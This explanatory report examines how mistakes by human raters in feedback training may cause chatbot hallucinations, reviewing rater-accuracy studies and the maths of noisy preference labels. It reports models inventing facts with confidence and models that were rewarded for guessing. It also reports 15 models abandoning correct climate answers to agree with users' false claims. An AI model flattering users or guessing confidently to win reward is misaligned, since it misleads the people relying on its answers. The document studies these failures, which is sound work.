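# How human feedback data quality affects hallucination in language models

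## How feedback reaches a chatbot, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, from the words so far, which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their makers have trained further, partly on people's judgements about which answers are good. These chatbots answer many factual questions correctly, but they occasionally state something false in the same fluent, assured tone, which researchers call hallucination. Raters are the people who judge, compare or write answers for training. They also make factual mistakes, so some of a chatbot's false statements may have started as a rater's mistake, though it is much harder to say how many.

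*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three made one up. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. A DeepSeek model gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001. None of the chatbots had searched the web.

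The invented birthday could have several causes. The training text may never have contained the real date, raters with no means of checking may have approved invented dates like it, or the developers may have tuned the model on tests that don't penalise wrong guesses. The three different dates suggest that the model had nothing to go on, since a rater who wrongly believed in 3 July would have pushed it towards 3 July every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word confabulation for this pattern, in which a model answers without the knowledge to support it and repeated tries disagree. Raters may still have contributed, because if they had often rewarded precise dates without looking them up, the model could have learned to supply any date. Deciding between these explanations takes some knowledge of where human judgement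 enters training.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out that this gives the model broad knowledge up to a fixed cutoff date, along with the errors, biases and stale information in the text. Most of the model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage, in which no rater judges its answers. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, and may well respond to one with a list of further questions.

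Raters next write good replies to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them, using the same next-word method on a far smaller set. If a reply contains a false sentence, the model learns to write it. Even a true sentence might do harm if the model hasn't learned the fact elsewhere, because imitating it trains the model to assert things without grounds. Kalai and colleagues mention work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning (further training on a small set) with new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

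Writing answers is slow, so developers also collect preference pairs. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. The label usually records only that choice, so the training data don't show whether the rater picked an answer for being true or for being clearer, longer or more polite.

Raters can't keep up with the huge number of answers that a training run generates. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well raters would like an answer. It gives each answer a single number, its reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

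P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability.

Suppose the prompt asks for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Answer A is an invented title, and answer B is "I don't know." The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.4, a difference of 1.1, so it predicts that raters would choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.1), or about 0.75. While the reward model is being trained, its penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, if the rater chose B. The larger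 penalty changes the rewards more. The calculation doesn't include whether an answer is true, so truth affects the rewards only as far as raters notice it and let it decide their choice.

In the next step, which gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike any that raters have compared. In the dissertation example, RLHF would favour the invented title over the admission of ignorance. It would probably favour other confident titles too, since the chatbot learns from whatever features the high-scoring answers share.

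Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets from preference pairs to chatbot without a separate reward model. In place of the reward it puts a quantity computed from the chatbot's own probabilities:

implied reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it much more likely than it was before, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Developers put these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chatbot until it predicts the raters' choices, so a wrong label affects the chatbot directly.

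Paid raters are one of several sources of feedback. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which supplies a great deal of data, but they have no instructions and often asked because they didn't know the answer. Another language model can also compare answers, following written principles. This costs little and the model doesn't tire, but it has usually learned from human judgements itself and may miss some of the same errors. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer against a known result, such as the value of an integral, a set of software tests or an answer key of dates. A false answer gets no reward, however convincing it looks, but someone has to supply a correct key, and many everyday questions don't have one. Companies seldom publish the proportions in which they mix these sources, so outsiders usually can't look up how much a given chatbot's training depended on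 raters.

### Which errors are hallucinations

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Other research uses the word more loosely. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 evaluations, published between 2019 and 2024, in which people checked model output for hallucinations. Most compared the output with a text the model had received, partly because 31 of the 64 dealt with summaries, where the source document is the natural standard. Only seven papers checked the output against outside knowledge, eleven left unclear what they had checked it against, and five didn't define hallucination. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure very different things.

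A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This narrow definition works best for tracing errors back to raters. Some related errors should be treated separately because they arise differently and raters play a different role in each.

Some hallucinations are reasoning errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. They class this as an "intrinsic" hallucination, one that contradicts the user's prompt. The model miscounted letters that were in the prompt, rather than lacking a fact about the world. A rater could have caught the error in a second.

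An answer may also contradict a text that the user supplied, for example by summarizing profits as rising when the attached accounts show them falling. A patient rater can catch this without knowing anything about the company. Answers about the news have a similar problem. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content.

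Outdated facts are hard to classify. A benefit rate or a minister's name may have been correct when the training text appeared and when a rater approved the answer, and become false later. No one made a mistake, but the chatbot's statement is now false, and if it presents the old fact as current, a reader cannot tell it from an invention.

A hedged wrong answer falls between a hallucination and an abstention, which is an answer that asserts nothing, such as "I don't know". For example, "Possibly in the spring, but I'm not sure" is wrong about Kalai's birthday, but it warns the reader. How to classify such answers is a matter of judgment, and different graders will classify them differently.

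Even with the definition fixed, a wrong mark on a test can be hard to interpret. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer missing from the key may still be valid, so the mismatch alone neither proves a hallucination nor identifies its cause. The same paper points to TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models repeat familiar human misconceptions. Unlike the scattered errors about birthdays, these errors can be stable, and the model may have absorbed them from text that many people believe. They are also the errors that raters are most likely to share, which makes the cause hard to identify because the training text and the raters would have pushed the model toward the same wrong answer.

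### Factual errors in current chatbots

The problem has shrunk but not gone away, so all of this still matters. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions with a net score from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The gain is larger than these scores suggest because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

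The same model answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, it answers about 12% wrongly and gives partial answers or none to the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that are not correct, so the rate for this model, the most accurate one, is roughly 12 in 21, or more than half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%, but it is a tiny model, so its low rate can hardly come from broad knowledge. It presumably declines most of the questions it can't answer. High accuracy and a low hallucination rate therefore don't always go together. The questions are hard by design, so these percentages shouldn't be read as the error rate of an ordinary conversation.

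Chatbots seem to do better on ordinary questions, but they still make mistakes. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But models repeatedly presented old information as current and stated rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole country. Several of these errors are outdated facts or missing caveats, and only some would count as hallucinations in the narrow sense. The results of an earlier check were worse. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models gave misinformation about fake content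 and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had published articles on them.

Research backed by UNESCO and University College London found a different weakness. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), the 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate when users pushed back. Missing knowledge does not explain this well, since the models had first answered correctly. *A practical risk framework* attributes such agreeableness to training on human feedback. If so, feedback could cause the problem even when no rater was wrong about the climate, because raters would only need to favor answers that agreed with them.

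### The claim and its rivals

The claim that rater error causes hallucination is really a chain of four premises.

1. Raters misjudge facts. They fail to recognise some false answers as false, or mark down some true ones.
2. The reward model learns these misjudgements, when it might have averaged them away. (In DPO the chatbot itself takes the reward model's part.)
3. Training on the misjudgements makes the chatbot state more falsehoods.
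4. The extra falsehoods account for much of the hallucination that persists in current chatbots.

The third premise, that there are more falsehoods, depends on what the model is compared with. It looks doubtful if the comparison is with the base model, because Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF, AI feedback and DPO have all reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But feedback can reduce hallucinations overall and still reduce them less than better feedback would. The fair comparison is with the same model after the same training on gold labels, meaning judgements from people with enough time, expertise and sources for their answers to be treated as correct.

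Most of the dispute will probably be over the fourth premise. If a chatbot gave 100 false answers on a test, and an otherwise identical one trained on gold labels gave 95, the first three premises would be true of the first chatbot and the fourth would be false.

The remaining errors have other explanations. One is a capability limit, because some facts appear too rarely in the pretraining text for the model to learn them. Another is falsehoods in that text, although *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretraining would produce errors even if the data were flawless. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also reward guessing. Finally, raters may prefer a confident style without being mistaken about any fact.

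These explanations can overlap, because what causes an error can differ from what lets it persist. In the birthday example, if the date was absent from the training text, no rater caused that gap. But a rater with time to check would have marked 3 July as wrong and preferred "I don't know", and enough labels like that might have taught the model to abstain. The missed error would then explain why the model kept giving wrong dates.

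## Rater accuracy: how often people miss factual errors

The premise that raters misjudge facts is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers can compare ordinary raters' judgments of chatbot answers with gold labels and count how often they differ. The few studies that have done this found many rater mistakes, and in two of them raters missed roughly four in five of the factual errors that more careful checkers found. But both figures have problems, and neither comes from the raters who train commercial chatbots.

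### Accuracy and agreement

A rater's accuracy is the share of their labels that match the gold labels. Two raters with the same accuracy can miss very different numbers of false answers. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are false. Anna approves all 100 and scores 80%. Ben catches 15 of the false answers but wrongly rejects 15 of the true ones, and also scores 80%. The miss rate, the share of false answers that a rater fails to recognise as false, is 100% for Anna and 25% for Ben. The miss rate matters more than accuracy for hallucination, because training may reward falsehoods that raters miss.

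Gold labels are expensive, so researchers often report how far raters agree with one another instead, but raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, five raters who learned as children that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon might all approve an answer that repeats the claim. Adding a sixth rater who believes it wouldn't help, and a quick search might not either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which includes a fact-check of chatbot conversations, mentions "zombie statistics", figures that persist because even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat them.

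If two raters give opposite verdicts on whether a claim is true, one of them is wrong. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students separately judged 200 claims from the FActScore dataset and agreed on 73% of them. Exactly one student was wrong on each of the other 54 claims, so at least 54 of their 400 labels were mistaken and their average accuracy was at most 86.5%. It may have been well below that, since the agreement rate doesn't measure how often both students were wrong.

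Most feedback data record which answer a rater preferred, and two raters can prefer different answers without either being wrong about a fact. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 graduate students an hour of training and had them judge 720 preference pairs from a dataset released by Anthropic. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open. Two students judged each pair and could choose either answer or neither. They made the same choice 59% of the time, compared with about 36% expected by chance. The students also scored each answer on its own, at a different time, and the preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Because the same person's judgments were this inconsistent, the preference labels can't carry much precise information about truth.

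### Crowd labels against careful ones

An early study that did separate facts from general quality is by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 texts, consisting of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, from four language models and from the human-written originals. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, marked each text for ten types of error:

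- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims to opinions or powers that a chatbot doesn't have
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of the material in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group of crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the ten error marks and sets the weight of unhelpful predictors to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. The other four types were also the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of texts.

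The regression's small weight on factual errors doesn't show that raters care little about truth, because it can't separate errors they missed from errors they noticed but didn't mind. Its factual-error marks came from crowdworkers, who missed most factual errors. Raters can't lower a score for a falsehood they don't notice, and a regression on unreliable marks will tend to understate how much the real errors matter.

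The raters also agreed less about facts than about anything else. Hosking and colleagues collected five sets of labels for 200 pairs of texts and computed Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. AC1 was 0.64 for factual errors, such as a false date, which look just like correct statements, and 0.94 for refusals, which anyone can recognize by reading the text.

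Inattention doesn't explain the gap. The researchers tested for it by slipping in texts that answered a different prompt, and raters scored these below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. But raters also erred in the other direction, marking the misplaced texts as factually wrong more often even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have decided that a text was bad and then suspected its facts too.

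In a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 answers, some under hidden instructions about style, such as to sound authoritative and persuasive or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the three authors carefully labelled a sample of 300 to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, authors | Lowest possible miss rate |
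|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If the true error rate was 20.3% and the crowd marked 4.3%, the crowd caught at most 4.3/20.3, or 21%, of the errors and missed at least 79%, even if every mark was right. This assumes the authors' sample was typical of the whole set.

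The crowd marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The authors found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and asserted less, but the crowd marked more errors in the cautious ones. A confident tone seems to have made raters less likely to notice false claims.

The "experts" were the authors, who had designed the experiment around this hypothesis and concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The sample was also small. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, about 60 each, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% about six. A few different verdicts would noticeably change the comparison between styles, but they would hardly affect the main result, since the crowd marked far fewer errors than the authors in all five styles.

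The researchers told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read a prompt and two answers and check both answers for at least seven kinds of error, so few raters can have looked up many facts.

Hosking and colleagues also found that overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may simply have liked a confident manner, without being misled into believing anything false.

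### When raters have the right answer in front of them

Raters do much better when they have a verified answer to check against. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic. One of its datasets has 827 questions that the organisers kept because they consistently provoke hallucinations. Seventeen models answered them, and two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to label the 14,059 answers as hallucinated or not. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model. For a second dataset of 4,000 answers, two trained research assistants used reference answers that domain experts had verified, and kappa was 0.92.

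One sample question asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the model answered 1945. According to the verified answer, he graduated in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. A rater who searched for the graduation year would probably find 1945 and approve the response. The question's mistake is obvious to a rater who is shown the verified answer, because it names a different university.

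It is tempting to put the 0.94 beside the 0.64 of Hosking and colleagues and read the difference as the benefit of knowing the answer. The two numbers aren't on the same scale, though. Both measures have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

but they correct for chance in different ways, as *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) points out when it reports both for its own graders. The choice can matter enormously when errors are rare. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had several people check the same passages of chatbot answers about health. Pairs of checkers gave the same verdict 84.5% of the time, and about 10.1% of all verdicts were "error". With both checkers in a pair assigned that pooled rate, kappa's chance agreement is 0.101² + 0.899², or 0.818. AC1 uses 2 × 0.101 × 0.899, or 0.182. The results are:

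kappa = (0.845 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 0.15

AC1 = (0.845 − 0.182) / (1 − 0.182) ≈ 0.81

The same labels therefore look almost worthless by kappa but good by the other measure. When nearly all passages are rated fine, agreeing on that rating raises kappa very little. Crowdworkers in the 2023 study also marked few factual errors, so their 0.64 might well correspond to a much lower kappa.

The two studies would still differ in other ways if both had used kappa. In the Arabic study, two annotators followed a fixed protocol to judge answers to factual questions, while the crowdworkers judged summaries and how-to guides for many things at once. Both figures also measure agreement, not accuracy. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when annotators have a verified answer, because they can then share a mistake only if both misread that answer or it is wrong. The Arabic results suggest that checking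 a statement against the correct answer is fairly easy and that most of the difficulty is in finding that answer, which raters comparing two chatbot responses usually have to do themselves.

### Raters who can search, and experts

Giving raters a search engine has had mixed results. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) compared crowdworkers who had limited time with OpenAI's GPT-4 at judging whether each of 100 long answers contained any factual error. They agreed on 61%. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. Even if every shared verdict was correct, this suggests the crowdworkers were right on at most about 70% of the answers (the 61%, plus 23% of the other 39%). GPT-4 judged that about half of the answers contained an error, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The 77% could easily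 be off by several points because it is based on only 30 cases.

Google DeepMind has since run a much larger test. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people from Prolific to use online research to judge 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Measured against a gold label for each sentence, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI system that searched the web and weighed the evidence.

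The 24.9% of ratings that were wrong isn't a miss rate, because it also includes true sentences that raters rejected and "can't confidently assess" responses, which the researchers counted as wrong. Combining ratings by vote helped only a little. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and taking the most common verdict raised accuracy only to 80.6%. If every rating had an independent 75% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time, so the raters must have tended to go wrong on the same sentences.

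Experience improved accuracy more than voting did. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking, individual accuracy without AI help had risen to 82.7%, which the researchers attributed to practice. Extra time may also have helped, since raters spent about 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first round and about 4.6 in the last, when some of them had AI assistance.

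On the 280 sentences where the AI system's confidence was lowest, the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the system. Showing raters the system's search results and quoted evidence improved their individual accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict did not help overall, because raters followed the verdict when it was wrong. The best combination used the system's verdict where its confidence was high and left the rest to raters who had seen the evidence, reaching 91.3% accuracy.

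Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, students training for medical work and AI researchers check chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section. GPT-5 looked for errors in the same sections. New judges from Prolific, which had certified them as either medical experts or skilled fact-checkers, then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. A single checker had caught only 21% of the errors according to the medical experts and 20% according to the fact-checkers, so about 80% were missed. The miss rate was high in all three groups, including medical professionals. When checkers did mark an error, they were usually right, as the medical experts upheld 87% of their marks and the fact-checkers 75%. GPT-5 caught between 71% and 80% of the errors.

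An 80% miss rate probably overstates how many plain falsehoods people overlooked. The judges saw comments from GPT-5 and the earlier checkers, and a persuasive comment may have swayed them. They also counted as errors some wrong citations and missing information, which the original checkers had not been told to look for. Where two judges saw the same section, medical experts disagreed on 19% of sections and fact-checkers on 33%, so their judgments are not a firm standard. But nobody re-examined most of the sections that both GPT-5 and the checkers had passed, so everyone may have missed some errors.

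Cecil and Freedman found the same pattern when they applied their method to MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers with error labels from experts. Medical experts reviewed a sample of sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had passed, and judged that 78% contained an error. Some errors seemed minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but others could have done harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

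Among short answers in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". This is the study's most worrying result for training data, because a preference label is also a judgment of a whole answer, and usually a quicker one.

### How paid raters work

Journalists have described how companies collect feedback, mostly from leaked documents and anonymous interviews. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. One instruction guide asks for "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is clear, natural and suitably warm. Accuracy is therefore one of several qualities a rater has to weigh, and the only one that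 may require research.

Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects are not allowed to use AI in their work. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, and people working on them said that employers had fired many for breaking the rule. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. The ban makes sense, because a company that pays for human judgement doesn't want a chatbot's. But it probably also makes ratings less accurate. In the Google DeepMind experiments, evidence gathered by an AI system helped inexperienced raters, although its verdicts sometimes misled them.

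Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they ignored the answers and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices mostly reduce how much a reward model can learn, while deliberately wrong ones teach it to prefer worse answers. One anonymous account can't show how common either practice is.

Google's raters have complained about having to rate answers on subjects they don't know. The raters work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, and until late 2024 they could skip prompts far outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater without scientific training who is given a specialised question about cardiology. Google then withdrew the option to skip such prompts. Android Authority quotes the new guideline, which told raters not to skip prompts that "require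 specialized domain knowledge" and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". A rater who follows it may approve a clear, well-organised answer about heart drugs without being able to judge whether the dose is right.

Raters also commonly complain about having too little time. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays a 2025 Guardian interview with a rater who felt pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that these raters' feedback helps to measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, their mistakes would distort Google's measurements of its products' accuracy but would not directly enter the training data. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports similar complaints about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, whose answers contractors reviewed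 "at breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour. None of these reports measures rater accuracy, but they make it plausible that some professional raters have no more time per answer than Prolific's crowdworkers.

### Carelessness, expertise and access

A rater can miss an error because they were careless, lacked expertise or couldn't access the facts. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart.

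Carelessness, where a rater has everything needed to spot an error but doesn't look properly, varies widely between studies. The success rate on the 2023 attention test was 97%, but *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants and offered a bonus for passing. Summaries are useful for studying carelessness because the source text contains all the facts a rater needs. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examines 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their source. A language model suggested possible errors and the researchers checked each suggestion, finding inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, or about a quarter. Some of these may have been hard to see rather than carelessly overlooked,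 but specialist knowledge or a better search engine would not have helped much.

Raters who lack expertise can read a response attentively and still miss its errors. The fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found at least one error in nine of 12 chatbot responses with factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up, and recognized the error. However, expertise is only a partial remedy, since medical professionals also missed most of the errors in the health answers. The medical experts who reviewed the disputed sections said in 12% of their judgements that they needed to do more research first.

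Lack of access means the rater has no source for the fact, or no time to consult one. The invented birthdays for Adam Kalai are an extreme case. If his birthday isn't in any source a rater can reach, even a careful, well-trained rater can't know that 3 July is wrong, and can at best mark it as unverifiable. Lack of time has a similar effect and may be the most common problem of the three. Raters in the 2023 study could use Google but had under three minutes, while the Arabic annotators had the verified answer and rarely disagreed.

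AI laboratories publish little about the factual accuracy of their own raters, so it is unknown how common each of these causes is among the people who train commercial chatbots. The Google DeepMind experiments provide the closest evidence, but their participants came from Prolific and were screened for general competence, not skill in checking facts. Academic studies also often leave out information about rater accuracy. Of the 64 human evaluations of hallucination that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, 27 gave no figure for agreement between annotators, and only 22 explained how they had checked the quality of the labels. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for ChatGPT work, told 404 Media that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement". These experts may well miss fewer errors than crowdworkers do, but outsiders can't check without a published miss rate.

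## Random mistakes and shared biases in labels

Raters miss many factual errors, but a reward model doesn't copy every label in its training data. It learns one way of scoring answers from many thousands of comparisons, so mistakes can cancel out only if they are in opposite directions. Whether the second premise holds, that the reward model learns raters' misjudgments, therefore depends on what kind of mistakes raters make as well as how many.

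### Random flips

Random label error is a mistake that is independent of the content and style of the answers, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose raters who never slip would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and slips reverse a fraction e of all labels. A label for A then comes either from a rater who preferred A and didn't slip or from one who preferred B and did. The observed preference for A is

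(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 75%, the observed preference for A is 65% at a flip rate of 20% and 60% at a flip rate of 30%. As the flip rate rises towards 50%, the observed preference falls towards 50% but stays above it, so A still wins. At a flip rate of exactly 50%, each label is equally likely to favor either response.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate of p corresponds to a reward difference of ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls from 1.10 at 75% to 0.62 at 65% and 0.41 at 60%. If A is true and B is false, random flips shrink this difference, but A still gets the higher reward. Even a rater who chooses at random, as one contractor admitted doing, is wrong only half the time. If such raters supplied a tenth of the labels, they would add about five percentage points to the error rate e.

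Random flips weaken the measured preference, so it takes more labels to detect. If a share p of labels would favor one response without flips, a flip rate of e shrinks the gap between that share and 50% from p − ½ to (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The sampling error for n labels is about 1/(2√n), so keeping the gap at two sampling errors takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. With p at 75%, that means about 16 labels without flips, 44 at a flip rate of 20%, 100 at 30% and 400 at 40%.

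Developers who know the flip rate e, the fraction of labels that are reversed, can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that multiplies the training penalty for the recorded label by 1 − e, subtracts e times the penalty for the reversed label, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. On average, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have given. The correction fails when e is one half, because the divisor is zero and the labels contain no information. The guide puts e between 5% and 20% for most real annotation.

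Finding out which labels are wrong is harder. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) proved a limit on how accurately this can be done for datasets with one label per pair. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and an analyst knows the true reward difference d. The analyst will still misjudge whether the label was flipped at least 1/(1 + e^|d|) of the time, where e ≈ 2.718. For a difference of 1.1, that is 25%, because a vote for the less popular answer might be a mistake or might come from one of the 25% of raters who really preferred it.

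Training can still be useful despite this limit. Luo and colleagues built a method that gives less weight to labels in strong conflict with the model's predictions, and reverses some of them. In their tests, as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the method's results did not get worse, while ordinary DPO's did.

### Voting and shared mistakes

Another remedy is to ask several people and take the majority judgment. If five raters judge a pair independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With nine raters, it will be right about 90% of the time.

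Now suppose the five raters share the same misconceptions, so they all judge 70% of pairs correctly and all make the same mistake on the other 30%. Each rater is still 70% accurate, but so is the majority vote, and adding a hundred more raters like them would not improve it. The raters in the Google DeepMind experiments fell between these extremes, since voting raised their accuracy only from 75% to 81%.

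Many preference datasets have just one label per pair. The averaging then happens inside the reward model, across pairs that resemble one another, and it has the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe it with a simple formula. If raters make a fraction f of the labels under conditions that shift their preference by δ, the observed preference is

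p + fδ

If a bias shifts 20% of labels by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the shifted preference but doesn't remove the shift. If raters would choose a true answer over a false one 52% of the time without the bias, a 3-point shift toward the false answer lowers that to 49%, and most labels then favor the false answer.

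Reinforcement learning can enlarge such a shift. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward difference. In an idealised version of RLHF, this multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When λ is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 3.3.

Raters who share an employer, instructions and working hours may also make correlated mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. Under the standard survey formula, which divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1, these raters provide as much evidence as about 48 independent raters. The real correlation among raters who train chatbots is unknown.

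### Experiments with corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the effect of random label flips using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Wu swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, chosen at random. Wu then trained reward models on each version of the dataset, with five runs of DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and three of Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). All the models ranked the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu had not changed.

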